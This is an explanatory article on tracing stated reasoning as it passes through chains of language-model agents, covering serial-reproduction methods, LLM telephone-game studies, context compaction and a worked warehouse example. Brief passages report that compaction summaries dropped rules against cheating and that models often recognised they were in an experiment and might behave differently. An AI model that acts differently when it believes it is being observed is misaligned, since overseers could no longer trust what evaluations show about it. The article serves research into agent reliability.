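# Tracing stated reasoning through chains of language-model agents

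## What is traced, and the experiments it comes from

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, reading files, calling tools and choosing what to do next. Several agents often share one task by writing messages to each other. One agent investigates and writes a message, the next reads it and continues the work, and a third may see only what the second wrote. The messages contain reasons as well as results. Some reasons are still intact several agents later, some are reworded or stated more confidently than they were at first, and many are lost. To trace these reasons, researchers have borrowed a method from psychology, where experimenters have been passing stories and invented languages down lines of volunteers since the 1930s.

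The written text matters because the successor often has nothing else to go on. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, says this happens when work outlasts a model's context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) and when several agents divide the work between them. In both cases, the first agent condenses its findings into a brief summary, and the next agent works from the summary without having seen the material behind it. The same thing happens within a single long run when software replaces the early part of the record with a summary. Any reasons the first agent wrote down are then in the successor's prompt, next to the instructions and the data, and the successor can build on them much as it builds on anything else there.

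### The cold store

An invented case helps to fix the terms. An agent is looking into temperature alarms at a refrigerated warehouse. It reads the sensor log and the maintenance schedule, and writes this note for the agent that will take over:

- **F1.** The cold store shows three temperature spikes near 02:00.
- **F2.** Defrosting starts at 02:00.
- **F3.** Defrosting is therefore probably the cause.
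- **F4.** One sensor is a replacement, so the third spike may be false.
- **F5.** Move defrosting to 04:00 and compare.

All of this is *stated reasoning*, meaning the reasons an agent writes down in its message or in its visible reasoning trace (the working that some models write out before they answer). Each line is a *fragment*, the smallest piece of stated reasoning that a researcher tracks on its own. F1 and F2 are premises, F3 is an inference, F4 is a qualifier, and F5 is a conclusion phrased as a recommendation. An attribution, such as "according to the maintenance log", would also be a fragment, though this note has none. How to divide the text is partly a choice. "Probably" in F3 is also a qualifier, and a stricter researcher would number it separately.

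A *transmission chain* is a sequence of agents in which each receives material from the one before and produces material for the next. One passage of text from an agent to its successor is a *hop*, and the text that crosses is the *handoff*. (Liu uses "handoff" for the operation of handing over. For tracing, the text is the more useful sense, since the text is what a researcher can mark and compare.)

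Suppose the second agent writes, "Three spikes around 2 a.m. line up with the defrost cycle, which is the likely cause. Shift defrosting to 04:00 and check again." Four fragments have *survived* the hop, meaning that a recognisable version of each is still present, but F4 is gone. Writing "2 a.m." for "02:00" changes only the wording. The third agent then writes, "The defrost cycle is causing the spikes." This is a *mutation*, a change in the claim itself, because F3 allowed for other causes and this sentence does not. It is also an *amplification*, an increase in a fragment's confidence, elaboration or number of carriers. Amplification can happen without mutation, as it would if the third agent passed F3 unchanged to four other agents.

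### What the agent wrote and what it computed

None of these terms refers to what happened inside the model. A language model produces text by numerical operations on its prompt and on what it has already written, and the reasons it gives are part of that text. They may describe what led to the answer, or they may be a plausible account that had little to do with it. The first agent in the cold store may have compared the log with the schedule, or it may have produced "defrosting" because maintenance manuals in its training data often give defrosting as the cause, and then arranged F1 and F2 around that answer. The note would read the same in either case. Only an intervention can test whether stated reasons cause answers, but a tracer can follow the five lines without knowing whether they do.

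Liu faced a version of this problem. When a successor fails, either the writer never understood the task or the writer understood it and left something out, and on real tasks nobody can observe what the writer knew. Liu therefore built 56 small text-based worlds whose rules the agents had to discover. The experimenter already had those rules as a finite list of facts and could grade any note fact by fact. These grades show whether a note is correct and complete, but they assess only the text and don't show why the agent wrote it.

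### Chains of people

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett devised the original method, which he called serial reproduction. His earlier experiments had dealt with how one person reshapes new material. In *Experiments on Remembering* (1932, reissued 1995), a chapter of his book *Remembering*, he studied how the changes made by many people accumulate, as in a rumour or a decorative design. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) describes the procedure. The first participant reads or hears some material and then tries to recall it. The second reads that recall and later tries to recall it in turn, and so on down the line.

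Bartlett's participants passed along Native American folk tales, descriptions of sporting events and other material. The material became much shorter and lost most of its detail, but kept its gist. His English participants dropped supernatural events that made no sense to them, or replaced them with more familiar ones. He concluded that people mostly rebuild memories from a general impression and what they already know, and seldom copy them. Participants passed on the folk tales more accurately than the other material, which he attributed to their knowing in advance how a folk tale goes.

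Bartlett measured little by present standards. Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, explains that his primary data were the successive versions themselves, which he read for qualitative changes. He started from three changes that the French psychologist Jean Philippe had found when people drew the same remembered object at intervals of a month or two: details drop out, some details grow until they dominate, and the whole drifts towards a general type. These resemble loss, amplification and mutation. Later experimental psychologists called Bartlett's studies methodologically loose, and Xu and Griffiths, in *How memory biases affect information transmission*, describe the materials as relatively uncontrolled. *Misremembering Bartlett* argues that neither his experiments nor his theory supports the lesson people often take from him, that remembering is always distortion.

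*Bartlett revisited* tested the effect of passing material on more directly. It compared one person repeatedly recalling a word list with a chain of people, each recalling the previous person's version. Recall of the studied words stayed constant for the single person but declined markedly along the chain. So something about passing the list between people, rather than repetition alone, causes the loss.

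By the time Mesoudi and Whiten wrote their review, researchers had made serial reproduction a quantitative method. In the typical design, the same original goes down several parallel chains, say four chains of four people. A change that recurs in every chain points to something the participants share rather than one person's quirk. The researcher either measures how the material changes or compares how fast different kinds of material degrade. In the studies reviewed, information about other people's social dealings outlasted equivalent non-social information, and descriptions of creatures and objects that broke a few intuitive expectations outlasted both ordinary and merely bizarre descriptions. Other chains converged on gender stereotypes. Tracing stated reasoning borrows most directly from the comparison between kinds of material. For example, one can start ten chains from the cold-store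 note and check whether the qualifier F4 survives less well than the recommendation F5.

In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) passed an "alien" language along four chains of ten participants to study iterated learning, in which a person acquires a behaviour by observing someone who acquired it the same way. The language had 27 written labels for 27 pictures, one for every combination of three shapes, three colours and three kinds of motion. The first participant in each chain trained on 14 randomly assigned labels and then had to label all 27 pictures, including the 13 not seen in training. Those answers became the language for the next participant. None of the participants knew they were learning from another participant's answers, and all of them thought they were just reproducing the language as best they could.

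Kirby and colleagues took two measurements. Transmission error was the average distance between each label and the label that the previous participant had given for the same picture:

E(i) = (1/|M|) · Σ LD(s_i(m), s_{i−1}(m))

M is the set of pictures, the sum runs over every picture m in M, and s_i(m) is the label participant i gave to picture m. LD is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other, scaled for length so that identical labels score 0 and completely different ones score 1. The labels *tupin* and *tupim*, which both appeared in one chain, differ in one letter out of five, so their distance is 0.2. The measure of structure was the correlation between how different two labels were and how different their pictures were, compared with the correlations from 1,000 random shufflings of the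 labels.

Error fell by 0.748 on average between the start and the end of the chains, and structure rose. Towards the end, some participants reproduced the previous language perfectly, including labels they had never seen. They could do this because the language had so few labels left. By the tenth participant, the 27 distinct labels had fallen to 2, 4, 5 and 4 in the four chains, and in one chain everything that moved horizontally was called *tuge*. In a second experiment, the researchers removed ambiguous labels from each training set without telling the participants, so that covering several meanings no longer helped a label get passed on. These chains ended with between 12 and 23 distinct labels, and the words developed separate parts for colour, shape and motion.

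Anyone tracing reasoning should take a warning from the first experiment. Copying between neighbours was at its best when almost nothing of the original was left. An error rate for each hop and a survival rate from the start of the chain are different quantities, and the first can look excellent while the second is close to zero. The two experiments together also show how far the result depends on what the procedure lets through, since the participants faced what was for them the same task in both. (There is a mathematical theory of where such chains end up, which ties the end point to what the learners expected beforehand.)

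### Agents in place of people

People can't choose to forget the original story once they have read it, so each volunteer can fill only one position in one chain. A call to a language model can start with no memory of earlier calls if the experimenter switches off any feature that stores them. The model then has only its training and the prompt to draw on, so the same model can fill every position. The experimenter can also log every input and output.

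The larger gain is that researchers can run the same hop many times. When one volunteer reads one version and recalls it once, nobody can tell how much of the recall was chance. Suppose a researcher gives the successor model the same handoff forty times and F4 appears in twelve of the outputs. The hop then passes F4 on about 30% of the time. But all forty outputs come from one model with one training history, so they are more like forty attempts by one person than single attempts by forty people.

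With agents, researchers can also change one part of a hop and keep the rest fixed, which is hard to do with people. In Liu's basic chain, eight agents each play one short game, or "life", in the same world. Each inherits only a note of at most 300 characters, which its predecessor wrote from the previous note and its own single life. All six models that Liu tested learned less this way than a single agent that played all eight lives and kept its whole history. When Liu let the writer read the full record of every earlier life but kept the 300-character limit, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss on the worlds where the loss was largest. When each new agent received the complete record, the loss vanished. For these agents, the loss came not from changing agents but from how little information was passed on, and above all from writing summaries of summaries. The human word-list comparison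 can't separate these effects, because each new person also received a less complete record.

Bartlett's participants wrote from memory, but an agent usually has the handoff in its prompt while it writes. Ordinary forgetting is therefore a poor explanation for what the agent leaves out, although models do use long prompts unevenly. The instruction and the length limit matter more.

In an early application to a language model, *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) used stories from five earlier experiments with people. The researchers gave each story to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT and asked for a shorter summary, allowing omissions. They fed each summary back in with the same prompt, for three steps, and ran five chains per experiment. At each step they recorded the proportion of each kind of information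 that remained. The summaries kept more of the content that people also tend to keep, namely stereotypes, bad news, gossip and threats. When an event was ambiguous, such as a man who "takes" an old woman's bag and could be helping her or stealing it, the summaries mostly gave the negative reading.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield's study used a model that is now several generations out of date, and they warned that the results might not carry over to other models. The study still shows that the method can be run on a language model. But most of the change happened at the first step, and the text was broadly stable after that, so a single summary would have been enough to reveal the biases.

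They also noted that their prompt mostly removes material, and that other instructions might have different effects. Recent work supports this, at least for fiction. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, ran stories through six stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising, and asked every contributor to make the story as creative as possible. The AI agents tended to preserve and elaborate on what they received, while people more often removed or substantially transformed it. The rate at which agents lose material depends heavily on the task, so no single rate is likely to hold generally.

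### Why reasoning is harder than a story

All the measures so far treat the material as a collection of separate items. That is tolerable for a story, where a retelling can lose the colour of the boat without changing the meaning of the rest. But the fragments of an argument depend on one another. In the cold-store note, F3 depends on F1 and F2 together, F5 depends on F3, and F4 weakens part of F1.

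The second agent's version kept everything except F4, so it scores four out of five, or 80%, on a count of retained items. But F4 was the only sign that one of the three spikes might not be real, and without it F1 looks more certain than the evidence justified. A chain that lost only F5 would get the same score, but its diagnosis would be intact and nobody would know what to try next.

A conclusion can also be passed on without its premises. Suppose that after four hops only "defrosting causes the spikes; move it to 04:00" is left, and an engineer then finds that the schedule was wrong and defrosting starts at 03:00. An agent that still had F2 could see that this correction undermines F3, but an agent that has only the conclusion has no way to make that connection. It may even supply a new reason, such as warm air from the coils, which would look like support for F3 but would not come from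 anything in the original note.

Something similar happened in Liu's chains. In one world, the inherited notes accumulated guesses about what had ended a life, and each writer could check them against only the last note and one new life. Writers with access to the full record found the rule. In the worlds with the largest losses, one model's notes included 47% of the facts when the writers had the record and 24% when they did not.

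The dependence also works in the other direction. If F3 disappears but F1 and F2 survive, a competent successor can infer F3 from them again, even though no agent passed it on. A forgotten name in a folk tale can rarely be recovered this way. A tracer of reasoning therefore has to record how the fragments depended on one another as well as which are present, and has to look for an explanation when a conclusion reappears.

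## How the chain is built and what it is compared with

To find out why F4 disappeared from the cold-store note, a researcher needs the second agent's full input and another chain that differs in one respect. With only one chain, the researcher can see that F4 disappeared but not why.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, write a single hop like this:

s(t+1) ~ T(s(t) | C)

Here s(t) is the text after t hops, so s(0) is the original note and s(1) is what the second agent writes after reading it. T is the model with its sampling settings, the bar means "given", and C is whatever the experimenter keeps the same at every hop, such as the instruction. The sign ~ means that the text on the left is drawn at random from the model's possible replies to the same prompt, some of which are likelier than others. Repeating the step N times gives the chain s(0), s(1), ..., s(N).

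In this formula, the next text depends only on s(t) and C. If F4 is missing from s(2), the agent that reads s(2) cannot look it up in s(0) and is unlikely to guess that somebody had replaced a sensor. For the formula to hold, the experimenter has to start every agent afresh and give it no shared files. If agents do share files, the formula needs a second input, x(t), for everything else the receiver sees: s(t+1) ~ T(s(t), x(t) | C).

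### What crosses the hop, and what else the receiver sees

The handoff can be a bare answer, a summary or a full reasoning trace. In the cold store example, the bare answer would be "move defrosting to 04:00", the summary the five-line note, and the trace everything the agent wrote while going through the log. A bare answer contains almost no reasoning to trace, but it is a good comparison because any reasons the successor gives must have come from the successor itself.

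Working systems mostly pass summaries. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction used in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Under this instruction, the model writes a handoff summary for another model, covering progress and key decisions, constraints and preferences, remaining steps, and critical data. The successor is then told that another model has produced "a summary of its thinking process". The list has no item for the reasons behind a decision or doubts about it, so F4 would be included only if the model writing the summary classed it as important context.

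Summaries also mix what the agent observed with what it inferred. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, analysed a widely used summariser and traced 83% of failed runs to an action that carried out a specific entry in a summary. Most of those entries had no support in anything the agent's tools or environment had returned. The figure does not measure how harmful unsupported entries are, because it covers only failed runs and successful runs may also have followed such entries. A tracer should record at the start which fragments are observations, like F1 and F2, and which are the writer's reasoning, like F3, because the successor may be unable to tell them apart.

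Whether the writer can see earlier reasoning is a separate choice. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied context compaction, which replaces an agent's history with a summary in the middle of a run. In one condition, they deleted the model's reasoning from the history before the summariser read it. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce a research paper from scratch, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such drop. These numbers are rough because they come from only three papers with two runs each, but they suggest that for some models the earlier reasoning contains something that the tool calls and messages do not replace.

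x(t) is the material the receiver can consult for itself. Salle and colleagues' agents kept their files on disk through every compaction. For the two models with the largest context windows, scores hardly changed when the researchers forced compaction earlier, even though the GPT models then averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. The researchers attribute this to the agents' ability to reread their own files. Consistent with this, in 44 real coding sessions where people gave the agent instructions along the way, summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. Code on disk shows what the agent is building, but an instruction to leave something alone often exists only in the conversation.

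Access to source documents affects any count of surviving fragments. An agent that can open the maintenance schedule may write "defrosting starts at 02:00" even if the handoff omitted it. A researcher measuring transmission therefore has to withhold the log and the schedule. Imitating a working system requires supplying them, but then a fragment's presence no longer shows that an earlier agent passed it on.

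### The instruction can create the result

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave the same 20 texts to chains that each followed one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They used six models and ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of model, instruction and text. At every step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

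They wanted to know how far the chains forgot their starting points. For each property they fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

If the slope s is 1 and the intercept I is 0, every text ends at the value where it began. If s is 0, all texts end at the same value. Perez and colleagues call the value that chains approach an attractor. Its strength is 1 − s and its position is I/(1 − s), the value at which a text would not change. Suppose I is 0.4 and s is 0.2. A text that starts at 0 ends at 0.4 and one that starts at 1 ends at 0.6, so both move toward the attractor at 0.5. The attractors were strongest under "continue", weaker under "take inspiration" and weakest under "rephrase", so looser instructions produced final texts that reflected the model more and the original less.

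Even a short instruction about accuracy can affect the results. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 social simulations that used language-model agents. The auditors reran five of them, including a 2025 telephone game (by a different Liu from the one in the previous section). In the original game, each agent was told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". The auditors kept this instruction in one condition, removed it in another, and in a further condition told the agents to be as inaccurate as possible. They ran five chains of 15 agents from each of 20 texts, for a total of 100 chains per condition. They scored the messages with SimCSE, a model that turns sentences into vectors so that their meanings can be compared numerically.

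Similarity fell significantly faster without the accuracy instruction (coefficient 0.011, p < 0.0001). If the coefficient is a difference in slope, as the auditors' wording suggests, it amounts to roughly 0.16 over fifteen transmissions, on a scale where 1 means identical. Chains without an accuracy instruction did not differ significantly from chains told to be inaccurate (coefficient 0.044, p = 0.079). The auditors take this as a sign that agents naturally distort messages unless told to be accurate.

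The second result is weaker than it sounds because the test statistics imply a standard error about ten times larger than in the first comparison, which leaves room for a sizeable difference between the two conditions. The model was also gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, from early 2024, and current models may react differently. The results still support the narrower conclusion that the high fidelity in the original game depended partly on a request for fidelity.

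An accuracy instruction can still be appropriate. The auditors criticize its use in studies that draw conclusions about people, but exempt studies of how machine collectives behave. A researcher tracing reasons through coding agents should use the instruction those agents normally get. Every chain has some instruction, since even "relay the message" is one. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked each agent in their 100-step chains to share "the important parts", so their results show what a model leaves out when asked to select.

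The auditors also showed six frontier models the instructions from published simulations, and the models correctly identified the purpose of the experiment in 65.2% of cases. An agent that recognises a telephone game might copy the message more carefully than it would in ordinary work, or might garble it because messages in that game usually get garbled. Placing the handoff inside an ordinary task makes the agent less likely to recognise the experiment.

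### Length, temperature and choice of model

In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), Zahn and Chana define the compression ratio as r = |input| / |output|, the length of the text before summarising divided by its length afterwards. They argue that summarising first removes exact values, edge cases and exceptions to general rules, and keeps the broad pattern. If they are right, F4, an exception to "three spikes", is more likely to be lost than F3.

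Testing this requires a character limit short enough to make the writer drop or shorten something. A limit of 150 does this for the cold-store note, which has about 230 characters. A limit of 300 leaves room for every fragment, so if F4 disappears under that limit, lack of space can't be the reason. Running both limits separates what a model omits even when it has room from what it omits only when space is short.

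A model's temperature setting controls how readily it picks a less probable next word. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had Llama-3.1-8B translate 30 news articles from English to French and back a hundred times, at five temperatures from almost 0 to 1. They measured factuality by splitting each version into single facts and having another model check them against the original article. At the lowest temperature, factuality fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. At the highest, it fell fastest and was still falling at the end.

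A word count would miss some of the changes, such as those in an article about two football associations fined after the booing of national anthems. At the lowest temperature, the article still mentioned the booing after a hundred rounds. At 0.5 it said the anthems had been "insulted", at 0.75 that the anthems themselves were "deemed offensive", and at 1.0 only that there had been "incidents".

Mohamed and colleagues also compared three prompts of increasing strictness. In the first they only asked the model to translate, in the second they also asked it to preserve all the meaning, and in the third they also explicitly banned adding, omitting or modifying details. Stricter prompts preserved more of the original. The researchers conclude that distortion is unavoidable but that low temperature and restrictive prompts reduce it. However, their models had only seven to nine billion parameters,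 and repeated translation distorts a text in different ways from a handoff between agents working in one language.

The effect of temperature also depends on the task. In Perez and colleagues' chains, raising it strengthened the attractors for rephrasing and taking inspiration, but not for continuing a text. They suggest that a higher temperature loosens a task's constraints, which makes little difference when the task is already open-ended.

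A very low temperature also makes forty runs of the same hop nearly identical, so the researcher learns little from them about how often F4 survives at the agents' usual settings. The sensible default is the temperature of the system under study, with a low-temperature chain as a comparison if the researcher wants to know how much of the loss comes from random sampling.

Most experimenters put the same model in every position. Mixed chains more closely resemble some working systems, but the results so far follow no simple rule. Mohamed and colleagues combined Llama with another small model, Mistral-7B. When the intermediate language was French, the mixed chains did slightly worse than either model alone. With Thai, they lost facts slightly more slowly than Mistral alone and much faster than Llama alone. Adding a third model, Gemma-2-9B, slightly slowed the loss in translation, but in rephrasing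 the three-model chains degraded fastest.

It also matters which model writes and which reads. Salle and colleagues had a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summaries for larger models. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well on PaperBench as with its own summaries. GPT-5.4 dropped to 0.43, the same score as without its earlier reasoning, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to 0.18. The researchers mention a shared provider as a possible explanation but did not test it. With two models A and B, a researcher can separate the writer's effect from the reader's by running all four pairings (A to A, A to B, B to A and B to B). If the chain picks models at random, the researcher can do this only by recording every pairing and having enough of each.

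### How many hops and how many chains

Long chains are easy to run but not always informative. In most of their conditions, Perez and colleagues found that the spread of text properties late in the chain differed from the spread after one step, so one step was not enough. But when they estimated the attractors from only the first ten steps, the predictions looked close, judged by eye, to the state of the texts after fifty. A researcher can start with ten steps and extend the chain only if the measurements are still changing.

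The number of replicates determines what a comparison can detect. Suppose F4 survives in 30% of 40 chains. The standard error of that proportion is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.07

and the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 44%. Forty chains per condition can reveal that a new instruction doubles survival from 30% to 60%. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 350 chains per condition.

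Running more chains from the same note does not show whether the result holds for other notes. A thousand runs of the cold-store note would show very precisely what happens to F4 but provide little evidence about qualifiers in general, because another note might have a more memorable one. The auditors' 100 chains per condition came from only 20 independent texts. Their statistical model allowed for differences between chains but had no separate term for texts, which could make the results look more general than they are. A study of qualifiers in general would do better to use many different notes with a few chains each, and to treat the note as the unit of analysis.

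### Taking the loss apart

Liu's experiment is the best model so far for choosing comparisons, because each condition differs from the next in only one respect. In one of the 56 worlds, a text screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the dials are right and the agent has made one other move first. If the agent doesn't finish within three moves, its life ends. The screen doesn't explain these rules, so the agent has to work out which of its actions changed the lamps or ended its life. A row of five marks shows its progress, and the score for a life is the highest mark reached, from 0 to 5.

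Each world comes in sixteen versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values. Consecutive lives use different versions, so the next player benefits from knowing a rule but not from a remembered sequence of moves. For each world, Liu also wrote a note of at most 300 characters that states all the rules. The reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with this note and 0.6% without it. A note within the limit can therefore hold everything a successor needs, and a successor that has the rules can use them.

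The six conditions differ in what the player receives and in what the writer of the note can see:

| Condition | What the player of the next life receives | What the writer of the note sees |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | nothing | no note |
| Oracle | the designer's note | no further note |
| Relay | a 300-character note | the previous note and its own life |
| Compaction relay | a 300-character note | the same, plus the record of every earlier life |
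| Record relay | the complete record of earlier lives | no note |
| Memory | its own whole history, as one continuing agent | no note |

Let R, C, F and M be the average scores in Relay, Compaction relay, Record relay and Memory over the last four of the eight lives. Then the loss splits into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

M − F is the loss from changing the agent, since both conditions include all the screens and actions. F − C is the loss from compressing a full record into 300 characters once. C − R is the loss from repeated compression, where each writer works from the previous note instead of the record.

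On the ten worlds where gpt-6.1-sol lost the most marks, its four scores were R = 1.65, C = 3.47, F = 4.29 and M = 4.24. The total loss (M − R) was 2.59 marks. Changing the agent accounted for −0.05 (M − F), one compression for 0.82 (F − C), and repeated compression for 1.82 (C − R), or 70% of the total. Liu gives a range of 70% to 82% for the two strongest models, so this is the lower end. For a weaker model, gpt-5.6-terra, repeated compression accounted for 40% of the loss and a single compression for about the same share.

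Liu also expressed the loss across all the worlds tested as a share of what a model gained from its own history, (M − R)/(M − S), where S is the Solo score. Depending on the model, between 19% and 48% of this gain did not pass through the note. After eight agents, most of the chains had reached about the level a single agent reached after four lives.

The upper figure of 82% is for gpt-6-astra, whose fresh agents with the complete record scored 0.49 marks higher than the single agent that had been present throughout. This gain from changing the agent reduces the total loss, so the share due to repeated compression looks larger. Repeated compression accounts for about 60% of the difference between Relay and Record relay. The ten selected worlds also exaggerate the loss, since some will have been chosen partly because the relay happened to go badly there. Across all 56 worlds, which avoids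 this selection effect, access to the record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that gpt-6.1-sol lost, or 61%.

Liu then tried to get the same benefit by improving the request. Using gpt-6.1-sol on the same ten worlds, Liu asked writers to revise the inherited note, which raised the Relay score only from 1.65 to 1.98. Asking for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open gave a score of 1.57. Allowing 1,500 characters helped much more, giving a score of 3.83, but allowing 3,000 brought no further gain. A writer who could see the full record reached 3.47 with only 300 characters.

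The instruction mattered so much in the telephone games because those agents had the whole message in front of them, and an instruction could change how carefully they copied it. Liu's writers often lacked the observations that would have revealed the rule, and no instruction could supply them. The results for gpt-6.1-sol fit this explanation. It lost 0.03 marks in the worlds it solved within two lives, against 1.01 in those it solved after the fourth life or never. A chain that starts from a finished, easily understood argument like the cold-store note may therefore lose much less than one whose agents are still working the problem out.

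Repeated compression is common outside the laboratory. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents summarise their history with a language model much as Codex does, and Codex displays a warning that several compactions can make the model less accurate. Salle and colleagues tracked whether three rules against cheating survived such summaries in a programming task. On average, the first summary had lost 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the request for the summary explicitly mentioned constraints. Part of this rise may come from differences in which runs reached the later summaries, because models varied in how often they compacted and how many rules they dropped. Still, once a rule is missing from a summary, a later summary written only from that one cannot recover it.

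But just keeping the full record somewhere may not help. Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file and told the agent where it was. Performance did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score dropped from 0.38 to about 0.24. Liu put the record directly into the writer's prompt, while these agents saw it only if they opened the file. In their tasks, most of what they needed was also already on disk.

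Liu's record of each life contains the screens and the actions but leaves out the agent's reasoning. This is an important gap for tracing reasoning, because successors with the full record could see that an earlier agent pressed a button, but not why. The experiment therefore measures how well agents pass on conclusions drawn from experience. It doesn't measure what happens when one agent reads another's reasoning trace, so it can't show whether the trace would have improved the notes or just filled them with an earlier agent's guesses.

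### A minimal design for the cold store

The same approach works for the five-line note with a few changes. In the base chain, the first handoff is the note itself, and four successors each read the handoff and write one for the next agent. They all use the same model at its usual temperature, with a limit of 300 characters and the plain request "write a note for the agent that will take over". They see neither the sensor log nor the maintenance schedule. Every other chain changes one thing:

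| Chain | Change from the base chain | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | the request adds "keep every reason and every doubt" | the instruction |
| Short | the limit is 150 characters | the length limit |
| Original in view | each writer also sees the first note | repeated compression |
| Trace | each agent also receives its predecessor's visible reasoning | access to reasoning left out of the note |
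| Sources | each agent can read the log and the schedule | what successors can restore from the evidence |
| Answer only | the first handoff contains only F5 | reasons that successors supply themselves |

If F4 disappears from the base chain but survives in the careful chain, the agents could have kept it and the plain request did not lead them to. If it survives only with the original in view, the loss builds up from note to note. If F3 appears in the answer-only chain as often as in the base chain, its survival in the base chain is poor evidence that anybody passed it on. (Chains with a single fragment deleted make the same check more precisely.)

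The trace chain is flawed because a reasoning trace adds length as well as reasons. A further chain could add the same amount of irrelevant warehouse text to test whether length alone changes what the next agent keeps. Changing one thing at a time also misses the effects of combined changes. For example, "Keep every doubt" may make no difference when there is room for everything but a large difference at a 150-character limit. Testing this requires a chain with both changes.

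The experiment runs 40 chains in each of the seven conditions, with four hops per chain, which takes 1,120 calls to the model. The researcher must then search the 1,120 resulting notes for five fragments, many of them reworded.

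## Dividing reasoning into fragments and planting marker phrases

The cold-store note had five numbered lines with one fragment on each, but most handoffs are paragraphs. Before searching 1,120 handoffs, a researcher has to decide what counts as one fragment, and every survival rate depends on that decision. The researcher also needs a way to follow a fragment once agents start rewording the text around it. The simplest way is to plant a rare phrase in the fragment and search for that phrase.

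### Cutting the text

Psychologists who study memory for stories have long divided texts by hand. Coders split the original story into idea units, each roughly a clause that expresses one thought, and mark which units appear in each person's recall. In propositional analysis, a stricter method that Walter Kintsch developed in the 1970s, coders rewrite each unit as a predicate with its arguments, so F2 becomes START(defrosting, 02:00). Coders should settle the list of units before they read any retelling, or they may define the units to fit what the retellings kept.

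In one of their studies, Ghafouri and Ferrara used a fixed list of 26 elements from a 195-word news article about library renovations, in 12 categories such as names, percentages, quotes and hedges. The elements in a list like this are easy to count, but the list gives the town's name the same weight as the hedge "likely to increase", and it doesn't record which elements support which.

When there are hundreds of different notes, researchers usually ask a model to split them. Most of the available prompts come from fact-checking and are designed to produce "atomic facts" that someone can verify one at a time, so they work poorly on reasoning. Under the prompt in *TriQua* (2026), the model first picks out sentences that a fact-checker could in principle verify, which excludes a recommendation like F5. Under the prompt in *PACE* (2026), the model has to write neutral descriptions and avoid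 "implications, conclusions, and consequences", which excludes F3 as well. With that prompt, the model would return only F1, F2 and perhaps the first half of F4 from the cold-store note. A tracer therefore has to ask explicitly for inferences, doubts and recommendations.

A model can also split text too finely. The worked example in *CLATTER* (2025) divides a caption about a blue motorcycle parked by paint-chipped doors into five propositions. One of them, "the doors are paint", is not a claim made in the caption. *PACE* guards against this by defining an atomic fact as one indivisible unit of knowledge, which may be longer than the shortest text that could stand alone.

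A workable rule for reasoning is to separate two pieces if one could disappear or change without the other and the difference would matter to the next agent. By this rule, F4 is two fragments, the observation that one sensor is a replacement and the inference that the third spike may be false. The second agent's version then keeps four of six fragments (67%), compared with 80% for the five-line list. If "probably" in F3 also becomes a fragment, the score is five of seven (71%), because the second agent kept it as "likely". The scores differ even though the note is the same in all three cases. Fact-checkers have a similar problem. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), the way a claim is split affects the verdict, and splitting does not help every verifier equally.

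The right fragment size also depends on the length of the text. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), software merges any piece shorter than 100 characters into a larger unit. That makes sense for a trace many pages long, but the longest line of the cold-store note has 61 characters, so the rule would merge fragments that a tracer needs to keep apart.

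A researcher can test whether the splitting lost anything, whatever the size of the fragments. *DecMetrics* (2025) computes a completeness score by rejoining the fragments and using a natural language inference model to judge whether they support the original passage. Such a model estimates whether one text must be true if another is. If the splitter had skipped F4, the other four fragments would no longer support the whole note, and the score should fall.

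### Recording what supports what

Argument annotation adds the links between fragments. In the usual scheme for essays, annotators label each stretch of text as a major claim, a minor claim or a premise, and mark whether it supports or attacks another. These links normally form a tree with the major claim at its root. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph instead, because trees are too restrictive for reasoning traces, where one step may feed several later ones and the model often stops to check itself. The graph has 8 kinds of node and 14 kinds of link. Each node is normally a sentence, but *ReasoningFlow* splits a sentence whose clauses serve different functions, such as one that gives an answer and then announces a check.

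The graph of the cold-store note has four links. Two run from F1 and F2 to F3, which they support only in combination. The third runs from F3 to F5, which F3 motivates. The fourth runs from F4 to F1, which F4 weakens, and this indirectly weakens F3.

A researcher can use the graph to roughly estimate the damage from losing a particular fragment, which a count of fragments doesn't show. Losing F3 breaks three of the four links, losing F1 breaks two, and losing F2, F4 or F5 breaks one. The kind of link also matters, because losing F2 makes the diagnosis look weaker than it was, while losing F4 makes it look stronger.

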